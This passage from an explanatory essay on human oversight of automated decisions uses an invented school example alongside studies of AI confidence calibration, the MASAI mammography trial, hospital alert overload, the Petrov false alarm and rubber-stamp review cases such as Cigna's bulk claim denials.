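The mathematics behind this is better established than the evidence that it works with real people. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers, giving them extra information, a strong bias or inconsistent accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag used some human labels, but their chest X-ray experts were simulated too. A school would need many past decisions by its teachers, along with the right answers. The teachers' accuracy may also change once they see only hard cases.

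The rule also means that the pupil with the new teacher misses out on human review because the teacher is new. This makes sense if the only aim is to reduce errors, but the pupil's parents may feel that the school still owes them a person's attention. The school could send the case to a more experienced colleague, if one is available.

### When the confidence is wrong

All these rules depend on the confidence being accurate. Suppose the software reports 95 percent confidence for a group of labels, but only 80 percent of them are right. With a threshold of 87 percent, the software refers none of them. Errors then cost the school an average of 20 per label, while referring each label would have cost 13. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each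 class of case.

The school could compare past labels with what happened to the pupils. If labels given with 95 percent confidence were right only 80 percent of the time, it could treat "95 percent" as 80 percent from then on. It should do this separately for different groups, since confidence can be accurate on average and still be far too high for recent arrivals.

If the software uses a language model, the confidence may be a number that the model writes alongside its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such numbers from 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A stated confidence of 95 percent gives a squared gap of 0.0025 when the answer is right and about 0.90 when it is wrong. Someone who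 guessed among the four options and always reported 25 percent would score about 0.19.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, including the recently released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so these figures don't measure calibration alone, and one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general. But the models differ enough that the school should test the one it plans to use.

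Even a very capable model can badly overestimate its ability on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. The researchers removed 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated, and had the model attempt the other 87. It had given itself an average chance of 61.7 percent, but it solved nine, or 10.3 percent.

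Solving nine open conjectures is a considerable achievement, and the model's confidence had some predictive value. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. For a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one higher confidence about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The test can't show whether the model's low estimates are any better, because it included only problems the model rated at 50 percent or more.

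The usefulness of such confidence depends on how the school refers cases. If it refers every label below 87 percent, the numbers must be calibrated. If it has 25 hours for review and refers the 500 least certain labels, the numbers only need to rank the labels roughly by how likely they are to be right. Calibration alone isn't enough for either method. Software that gave 98 percent confidence to all 10,000 labels would be perfectly calibrated overall, since 98 percent of them are right, but the school couldn't use those numbers to choose which labels to check.

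### Showing confidence to the reviewer

A system can also display its confidence and let the reviewer decide how much weight to give it, rather than using confidence to choose which cases to refer. The results have been modest. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which displaying confidence helped people trust a model when they should, but wasn't enough to improve their joint decisions. In its own experiment, people made better decisions when the calibrated numbers were adjusted according to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and losses. This suggests that an accurate number may not be the most useful one to show. Adjusting the number also raises an ethical problem, because the reviewer no longer sees the system's best estimate.

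An AI's certainty can affect how confident people feel without helping them decide. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the AI's uncertainty had no effect on their confidence or on how much they said they relied on the system.

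People also make poor use of a system's overall record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, saw an AI's answers and then saw its explanations. They knew the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8 percent of the time. The explanations made them more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8 percent. The group would probably have done much better by copying the AI. Participants who had been surer of themselves at the start were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI, which would be sensible if they were right more often than the others.

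More specific information looks more promising. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing particular evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12 percent. It also cites a 2020 medical study by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues in which AI advice led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores. The traffic lights that helped physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial also showed confidence, but alongside other information.

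A *prediction set* shows doubt by listing every answer the system can't rule out. A marking tool might return "B or C" instead of "B, 70 percent". Conformal prediction can build these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time, provided that new cases resemble those used to calibrate the method. That rate is an average across cases and may not hold for a particular pupil.

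*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is unclear how a person should best use such a set. A teacher who sees "B or C" might choose between the two grades, treat the set as a warning to mark the essay again from scratch, or give an A because of something the tool missed. The guarantee applies to the set and doesn't establish which of these is best. When there are only two labels, a set containing both, such as "at risk or not at risk", shows the teacher only that the software can't decide, so the school might as well treat it as a referral.

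### Sorting mammograms by risk

Breast screening provides the best real-world test of using a machine's estimates to decide how much human attention each case gets. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which AI software helped decide how many radiologists would read the images.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, after first reading the images without the marks. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests,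 but had instructions to recall those in the riskiest 1 percent except for obvious false alarms.

An interim analysis of the first 39,996 women in the AI group shows how strongly the score separated the cases. The table omits 306 examinations the software failed to score.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
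| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The score measures the risk of cancer rather than the software's uncertainty, but in screening the two rise together. Cancer is so rare that radiologists found it in only 28 percent of the riskiest 1 percent of examinations. "No cancer" was still the more likely answer there, but it became less certain as the score rose. At the invented school, the pupils with the highest risk may be the clearest cases and the uncertain ones may be in the middle, so sending teachers the riskiest pupils would be a mistake.

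*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the whole trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, they did 44 percent fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was not significantly higher.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5 percent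 of the women without cancer.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" because there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. That is true of the women in the trial, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher than without it. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it did.

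This is strong evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the sorting contributed. The radiologists also had the scores and the marks, which may explain much of the improvement in detection. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless cancers.

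MASAI also did not test whether software can clear women by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. At 50 readings an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist spends about 100 hours reading mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer found. If radiologists stopped reading these mammograms, they might save more lives by using the time elsewhere, but health authorities would have to decide whether that justifies missing those cancers.

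Sorting also can't protect patients whose cancers get a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, in Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87 percent of cancers detected at screening but only 45 percent of interval cancers. A newer version raised the share for cancers detected at screening to almost 94 percent but left the share for interval cancers practically unchanged. Many interval cancers may have been invisible at screening, so a second reader wouldn't necessarily have found them. But a hospital that judged the software only by the cancers its radiologists detected would overestimate how well the software sorts the rest.

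### When the teacher is unsure

Referring a case to a teacher does not remove the uncertainty, since the teacher may be unsure too. Li and Su (2026), in *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, propose that doubt can usefully prompt a teacher to check the evidence or ask someone else. Their model is a set of untested propositions about teachers who choose to consult generative AI, for instance to draft feedback or organise notes before a referral to specialists.

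Li and Su separate doubt about the pupil from doubt about procedure. A teacher may not know whether a pupil's silence means confusion or shyness, and may also not know whether the school allows AI summaries in a referral. Clear rules can remove the procedural doubt, but they can't show what the silence means. The model connects rules, doubt and conduct in five propositions:

1. Teachers who find the rules and roles clear will feel more accountable for decisions they make with AI.
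2. Teachers who feel more accountable will use AI more responsibly, for instance by verifying its claims and overriding it when the evidence warrants.
3. Clear rules will improve conduct partly through this sense of accountability.
4. Teachers who recognise their doubt and know how to deal with it will verify and escalate more than teachers who are wrongly certain or who have more doubt than they can manage.
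5. Teachers who understand AI better will be more likely to turn doubt into checking, and less likely to accept an output because of misplaced confidence.

The fourth proposition, the most relevant to referral, implies that a school shouldn't try to make teachers feel as certain as possible. A fluent AI summary can remove a teacher's doubt without adding any evidence about the pupil. Repeating the question until the AI gives the same answer several times isn't independent confirmation either.

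The proposition is plausible, but it could easily become circular. If researchers call doubt "manageable" whenever the teacher responds well, no result could disprove the proposition. To test it, they would have to measure teachers' skills beforehand and the ambiguity of each case, both separately from how the teachers feel. Li and Su recommend measuring ambiguity and confidence separately, and recording teachers' judgments before and after they see the AI's output. For cases with no single right answer, Li and Su recommend that experts rate the teacher's use of evidence without knowing which kind of help the teacher had.

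Li and Su acknowledge that more checking would not prove that the decisions were better. Checking also takes time. They suggest that schools tell teachers what they may delegate to AI, what they must verify, who has authority over the decision and whom to consult when a case is beyond them. They expect that without this help, a teacher with too much doubt may defer to the AI or fail to decide at all.

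## Indecision: when no one decides in time

Indecision means failing to decide, whether or not the evidence is sufficient. It often goes with uncertainty, but either can occur without the other. A teacher who can't tell whether a pupil is at risk may still decide to arrange help. Another teacher may be sure that a pupil needs help but keep putting off the call to the parents.

Referring a case to someone else isn't indecision if that person has the authority and time to decide it. Waiting isn't indecision either if the teacher knows what information is coming, roughly when it will arrive and what they will do when it does. A teacher waiting for Thursday's reading test meets this standard, but one who wants to "keep an eye on" the pupil probably doesn't.

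A reviewer may hesitate while still intending to choose, or may abstain, for instance by leaving the form blank. Colleagues may pass a case around, as when the class teacher sends it to the counsellor, who sends it to the head of year, who asks for the class teacher's opinion. Everyone may also leave the case alone until the default action takes effect. If nobody opens the file, a school can be indecisive even though none of its staff hesitated.

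### What happens if nobody answers

When no one decides in time, the default action matters more than the reason. If one teacher agonises over a pupil's file for a month and another never opens theirs, both pupils get the default outcome.

Silence is dangerous when an action that does grave or irreversible harm will proceed unless someone stops it. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes an extreme version of this arrangement that Soviet officials discussed in the 1980s. During a crisis, a reserve command post would have launched nuclear missiles automatically once it had confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders, so the leaders' silence would have helped to trigger the launch. The idea did not win enough support, and according to Podvig the system never operated this way.

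When an action can't proceed without approval, a lack of response is dangerous if doing nothing causes harm. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, an analysis of cases from the health system for US veterans, describes biopsy results that went to a clinician on maternity leave, with nobody else assigned to read them. An AI agent that pauses for its user's approval can likewise leave an urgent job half done if the user doesn't respond.

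Requiring approval doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that the US Patriot missile-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having human operators in the loop.

### What a day's delay costs

Suppose the invented school's software flags a pupil, and the flag has a 0.6 probability of being right. Acting on a false flag costs 50 units of harm, and ignoring a true one costs 80. Each day's delay costs 3 if the pupil is at risk. The average costs are then:

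- acting now: 0.4 × 50 = 20
- never acting: 0.6 × 80 = 48
- waiting: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 a day

The teacher should therefore act now rather than ignore the flag, even though there is a 40 percent chance that the flag is wrong. Waiting is better still if it brings information that shows whether the flag is right, because the school then avoids both errors. But the delay must do less harm than the 20 it prevents. At 1.8 per day, the answer has to come within about 11 days (20 ÷ 1.8).

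If the information has only an even chance of settling the matter, the limit falls to between five and six days. It also falls if the flag is more likely to be right. At a probability of 0.9, the expected loss is only 5 from acting now and 2.7 from each day of waiting, so it isn't worth waiting even two days.

Waiting without learning anything is worse. Helping an at-risk pupil on the first day prevents 80 units of harm, and each day of delay reduces that by 3. After about 16 days, the expected benefit of helping is smaller than the expected harm of helping a pupil who doesn't need it. The teacher would then be right not to help, even if helping would have been right on the first day and they have learned nothing new about the pupil since.

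On the same figures, the school should start help automatically unless someone objects, because if nobody answers, the average cost is 20 when help starts and 48 when the flag lapses. If the flag would instead move the pupil to another school, and a wrongful move cost 200, acting would cost 80 on average, so the school should require approval.

In practice, the harm from a delay varies from day to day. A pupil may lose nothing over the summer holiday and a great deal in the fortnight before an exam. The school would also have to estimate this harm, but even rough estimates would be enough to tell whether a reviewer has two days or two months.

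### Unanswered alerts in hospitals

Hospitals often work on the rule that nothing happens without approval. Software notifies a doctor of an abnormal result, but the patient gets no further tests unless the doctor orders them. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (2009) reported that more than 40 percent of US veterans whose screening test found blood in their stool might not be getting a timely colonoscopy. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* examined 1,654 reports on patients who had already gone home from an Australian emergency department. Before the hospital introduced an electronic system for acknowledging results, 487 of these reports had no record of acknowledgement. Doctors may have read some of them without recording it, and not every report would have needed a response.

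The veterans' cases show how such gaps arise. One clinician received more than 100 notifications a day and missed test results. Another, covering for a colleague, received more than 200 in one day and overlooked an abnormal result. A third went through several results at once, missed a positive stool test and never ordered the colonoscopy. None of them seems to have hesitated between two options. The cases come from investigations of things that went wrong, so they don't show how often this happens.

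Doctors who override an alert have responded to it, but an override can also postpone the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, software advised doctors on high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of its 1,243 alerts, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They put off another 182 alerts by choosing "Remind me next visit", 18 of them more than once. In some comments, doctors passed responsibility to another physician. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against treating overrides as a sign of fatigue or inattention, because the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason to depart from it.

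Needing to repeat a blood pressure measurement is a good reason to wait, provided that someone repeats it. A hospital can't detect indecision from the override rate alone, so it should also check whether the promised measurement or conversation took place.

Too many alerts make people more likely to leave them unanswered or override them carelessly. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research in which doctors overrode a median of 87 percent of warnings about drug interactions. It also describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 percent fewer alerts, and staff accepted the new version more readily. According to *Identifying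 false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), overriding can become a habit, and clinicians then miss warnings that could prevent harm.

Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts itself affects how people respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses assessed their own vigilance, and wards with more alerts may simply have been busier.

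### Taking back control of a car

A driver taking over from an automated car has seconds to act, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines take-over time as the time from a request or a critical event to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It compiles 520 average times from 129 studies, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour covers about 85 metres.

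Drivers needed 1.33 seconds longer to take control of the car when they had been using a handheld device. They were a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. In a few studies, a sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual request. The alert in the Tempe crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to be of any use by these standards.

Only part of this time can be indecision, because the driver has to notice the request, understand the situation, choose a response and get their hands and feet back to the controls. The car keeps moving throughout, so a designer has to allow for the whole delay.

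Drivers who had more time before the car reached its limit took 1.35 seconds longer to respond. The longest average take-over time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They could presumably have acted sooner but saw no need to, so a long take-over time in a calm situation doesn't show that drivers would be equally slow in an emergency.

Designing for the average would still be a mistake. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can be much slower than the average and that collisions happen at the extremes. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver who takes the wheel within two seconds may steer into the next lane. Almost all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response can't injure anyone.

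### People who decline to choose

Sometimes people have all the information they are going to get and still don't want to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants knew each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. A group of 60 had to choose a patient, while a group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". Those 62 participants answered 15 questions each and chose the coin 275 times out of 930.

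If people chose the coin only when they had no preference, forcing them to pick a patient should divide them about equally. On one question, 35 people chose the coin, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. Splitting the 35 equally would give roughly 40 votes to 22, but the group that had to choose a patient split 54 to 6. Many people who would choose the coin apparently lean towards one patient but would rather not act on that preference. The two groups contained different people, but the researchers also rejected the equal split statistically across all 15 questions.

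A second experiment looked for the reasons. McElfresh and colleagues wrote several mathematical models of indecision and fitted them to each person's answers. In the simplest, a person values the patients at *u*(A) and *u*(B) and gives each possible answer a score:

- choose A: *u*(A) − *u*(B)
- choose B: *u*(B) − *u*(A)
- flip a coin: a fixed threshold, λ

The probability of an answer is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three answers. If A is worth 0.5 more than B and λ is 1, the person flips a coin 55 percent of the time, chooses A 33 percent of the time and chooses B 12 percent of the time. If the difference grows to 2, the person flips a coin 27 percent of the time.

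The other models assume different reasons for choosing the coin. The table covers the 106 participants who chose it at least once.

| The person tends to flip a coin when | Participants this model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients are of similar value | 29 |
| Both patients have strong claims | 22 |
| One patient has a much stronger claim | 11 |
| Neither patient has a strong claim | 8 |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

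For the other 36 people, a neural network, a standard model of choice or random answering fitted best. With only 20 answers to fit for each person, the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But the results suggest that people decline to choose for different reasons, and that similarity between the options is only one of them. Surprisingly, the last model, which represents conflict between a patient's good and bad points, fitted nobody best. This may be because the researchers tested only one, rather demanding, version of it.

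The experiment measured abstention rather than delay. A coin toss gives someone the kidney at once, whereas a committee that can't agree may leave both patients waiting.

AI models seem much less likely to abstain. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave similar choices to several language models, which rarely chose the coin. Replacing the coin with answers such as "I need more information" made little difference. The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. These models did start to choose the coin, but in more than 60 percent of the cases where they chose it, the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. A firm recommendation from a model that rarely abstains could end a reviewer's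 hesitation while hiding that people disagree about the case.

### When reviewers disagree about values

The school's counsellor and head teacher may agree on the facts about a miserable pupil with good marks but disagree about whether the pupil counts as at risk. Another month of test results won't settle that, and the delay harms the pupil.

A casting vote gets the pupil an answer, but it can hide a reasonable objection. If the school records who disagreed and why, it can change the rule when the same dispute recurs. A coin toss would also be quick, and might be fair between two pupils with equal claims to one place, but it would be a poor way to decide what "at risk" means, because similar pupils would get different answers.

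### Petrov and the 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at their command centre near Moscow, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Sunlight had triggered it. People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war by holding back, which raises the question of whether he made a decision or merely failed to make the one his job required.

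Petrov did hesitate. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled staring at the screen for a few seconds, unable to move. He also said, "There was no rule about how long we were allowed to think". According to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he took five minutes to reach his conclusion.

But the crew used those minutes to look for evidence. They checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite images did not confirm a launch. Petrov also doubted that the United States would begin a war with so few missiles. The wait was justified because the checks took only minutes and could change his mind.

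He then phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. Telling his superiors that the computer was wrong was a decision, even though Petrov's explanation to GBH, "I won't be the cause of World War III", could suggest that he was refusing to take part. Someone who only wanted to avoid responsibility could have said nothing or passed on the computer's warning without comment.

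The effect of Petrov's silence would have depended on the system's default action. In Podvig's account, the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and it apparently reached the General Staff. If Petrov had said nothing, his superiors would have had the alarm without his warning that it was false. In the popular version, the alarm would go no further unless Petrov passed it on, so silence would have been enough to stop it.

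Podvig also doubts that Petrov's call prevented a war. The Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its territory, and officers at higher levels would probably have recognised the alarm as false. Before any explosion, the most they could have done was issue a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The BBC instead describes a protocol of retaliation and says that a counterattack would have been almost certain. The surviving records are incomplete, but Podvig's version is more convincing because it explains what each command centre could do. His version doesn't make Petrov's decision any less sound, since Petrov had to judge the alarm without knowing how his superiors would respond.

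### Getting a decision in time

A time limit helps only if something happens when it expires. The school could give teachers five days to answer a flag and start help automatically if nobody does. On the earlier figures, the average loss from an unanswered flag would then be 29 (9 from the delay and 20 from acting without further information), compared with 48 if the flag lapsed. The limit should depend on how long useful information takes to arrive. People may use all the time they are given if the limit is too long, as the drivers did, or rely on the machine if it is too short, as the pathologists did under a ten-second countdown.

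The school could instead send unanswered flags to a named senior colleague. This kind of escalation worked during a Soviet false alarm in January 1978. A radar unit ran its computer in training mode without telling its superiors, and the simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre as a real one. According to Podvig, the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. It had both the authority and the time to do so. Escalating to someone like the clinician with 200 notifications in a day, who had the authority but not the time, would only move the delay to another person.

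A second reviewer can catch mistakes but also creates disagreements. Suppose two teachers independently review each flag, and each would approve help for 80 percent of at-risk pupils and 10 percent of the others. They will disagree on 32 percent of the at-risk pupils and 18 percent of the others. Whether those pupils get help then depends on how the school handles split decisions.

| Rule | At-risk pupils who get help | Other pupils who get help |
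|---|---|---|
| One teacher decides | 80 percent | 10 percent |
| Both must approve | 64 percent | 1 percent |
| Either may approve | 96 percent | 19 percent |

Requiring both approvals makes sense for an action that is hard to undo, such as moving a pupil to another school. For extra tutoring, one approval should be enough. The teachers will miss some of the same problems, so the second teacher will add less than these figures indicate. Each may also leave the checking to the other.

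Reversible interim measures are often the best remedy because they make waiting less harmful. Suppose the school can offer a flagged pupil temporary tutoring that costs 5 and reduces the harm of delay from 3 a day to 1. If the answer takes ten days, the average loss from waiting falls from 18 to 11. Waiting also remains better than acting at once for up to 25 days, rather than 11. The Soviet preliminary command served a similar purpose by preparing for a launch while leaders waited for confirmation.

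Some decisions have no such halfway step. Surgeons can't split a kidney between two patients, and nobody can take back a missile strike. Even tutoring has a disadvantage, because once it begins, deciding whether the pupil needs it no longer seems urgent. The school should set an end date and name the person who must decide by then.

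## When human review is only a formality, and what the law requires

A reviewer who has to answer quickly can meet every deadline by approving everything. Review is a formality when the reviewer would approve the output whatever the case file contained. This can be worse than having no reviewer, because a parent who sees a teacher's signature on one of the invented school's labels will probably assume that the teacher read the file, and may not think to challenge the label.

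### How a reviewer becomes a formality

Reviewers rarely choose to do the job badly, but employers often make it hard to do well, usually by giving them too little time. If the school expects a teacher to sign 300 labels in two hours, the teacher has 24 seconds for each instead of the three minutes a proper check takes. Targets make this worse because managers can count signatures much more easily than mistakes.

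Some reviewers have time to check an output but no power to change it, while others have the power but face consequences for using it. The EDPS's briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), notes that operators may leave an output unchanged because they fear it will later prove correct. A teacher who accepts a wrong label can blame the software, but one who overrides a correct label takes the blame alone, so a teacher who mainly wants to stay out of trouble will accept the label.

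The override rate doesn't show whether a review is genuine. A perfect reviewer at the school would change 200 of the 10,000 labels, but a reviewer who changed 200 labels at random would have the same override rate. The time spent on each case is better evidence, because a reviewer who spends one second on a file can't have read it.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna is the best-documented example. In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

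Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Each month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

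The 300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. They would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each, which is full-time work for more than 40 doctors over the same two months.

Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it on cost. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. It expected to reject about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejected claim. A real review of each claim would have cost more than that, so the savings depended on no doctor reading the files.

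Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one would have required a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand without anyone reading the file.

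Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It stated that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94 percent of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1 percent of all claims. Patients have already had their treatment, doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and most patients pay nothing extra. These are good reasons to think the system does less harm than the number of denials suggests. But Cigna also stated that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and it did not explain what they could review in 1.2 seconds. Its statement that matching codes involves no algorithm or AI doesn't explain this either.

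Policyholders suing Cigna in California accuse it of denying claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

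That ruling let part of the case continue but did not establish that Cigna had broken the law. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed that August, both sides were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

### Poland's job centres

Cigna's doctors could, at least formally, reject a denial. Poland's employment advisers had less discretion, because the rules made it hard to change a profile even when a manager didn't forbid it.

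HIIG, a German institute for internet research, describes how the profiling system scored each unemployed person's answers to fixed questions. One question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 possible answers. Based on these scores, the system placed 2 percent of the unemployed in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting help.

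The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers changed fewer than one profile in 100. Confidence in the system is unlikely to explain why they changed so few, because in the government's own evaluation 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The profiles could still have been accurate but useless to advisers, so these figures don't prove that advisers were approving profiles they thought were wrong.

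Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The court agreed in 2018 and the profiling stopped the following year, but no ruling settled whether the advisers had ever had real control.

### Uber's dismissed drivers

In 2021, the district court in Amsterdam examined what human reviewers had contributed in a case about Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud, and the drivers argued that a machine had dismissed them. Uber replied that employees on a specialist risk team had investigated each case, and the court accepted this explanation.

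The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what those employees knew or what qualified them to judge the cases, and none of them had spoken to the drivers before the dismissals.

The two courts differed in how much proof they wanted. A driver can't see what Uber's risk team does, so a court that expects the driver to disprove the company's account will nearly always conclude that a human was involved. The appeal court's approach is fairer, because the company has the records. It also shows organisations which records to keep. A name in a log would not have helped Uber much, but notes on what an employee checked and why they rejected the driver's account might have.

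### When a decision is "solely" automated

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated processing. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person affected explicitly consents. Even then, it must provide safeguards, normally including the person's right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

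Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may hope to avoid it by adding a human signature. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, under which human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Under these guidelines, Cigna's doctors would probably have met the competence requirement but not the data requirement, because they didn't open the files.

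The rule is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for someone who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

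The Amsterdam court looked at what the reviewers did, while the Court of Justice looked at how much the outcome depended on the score. The second approach helps people who can't find out how staff handled their case. But it doesn't distinguish a lazy lender from a careful one that usually follows a score because the score is usually right. The Court of Justice set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so national courts will have to decide.

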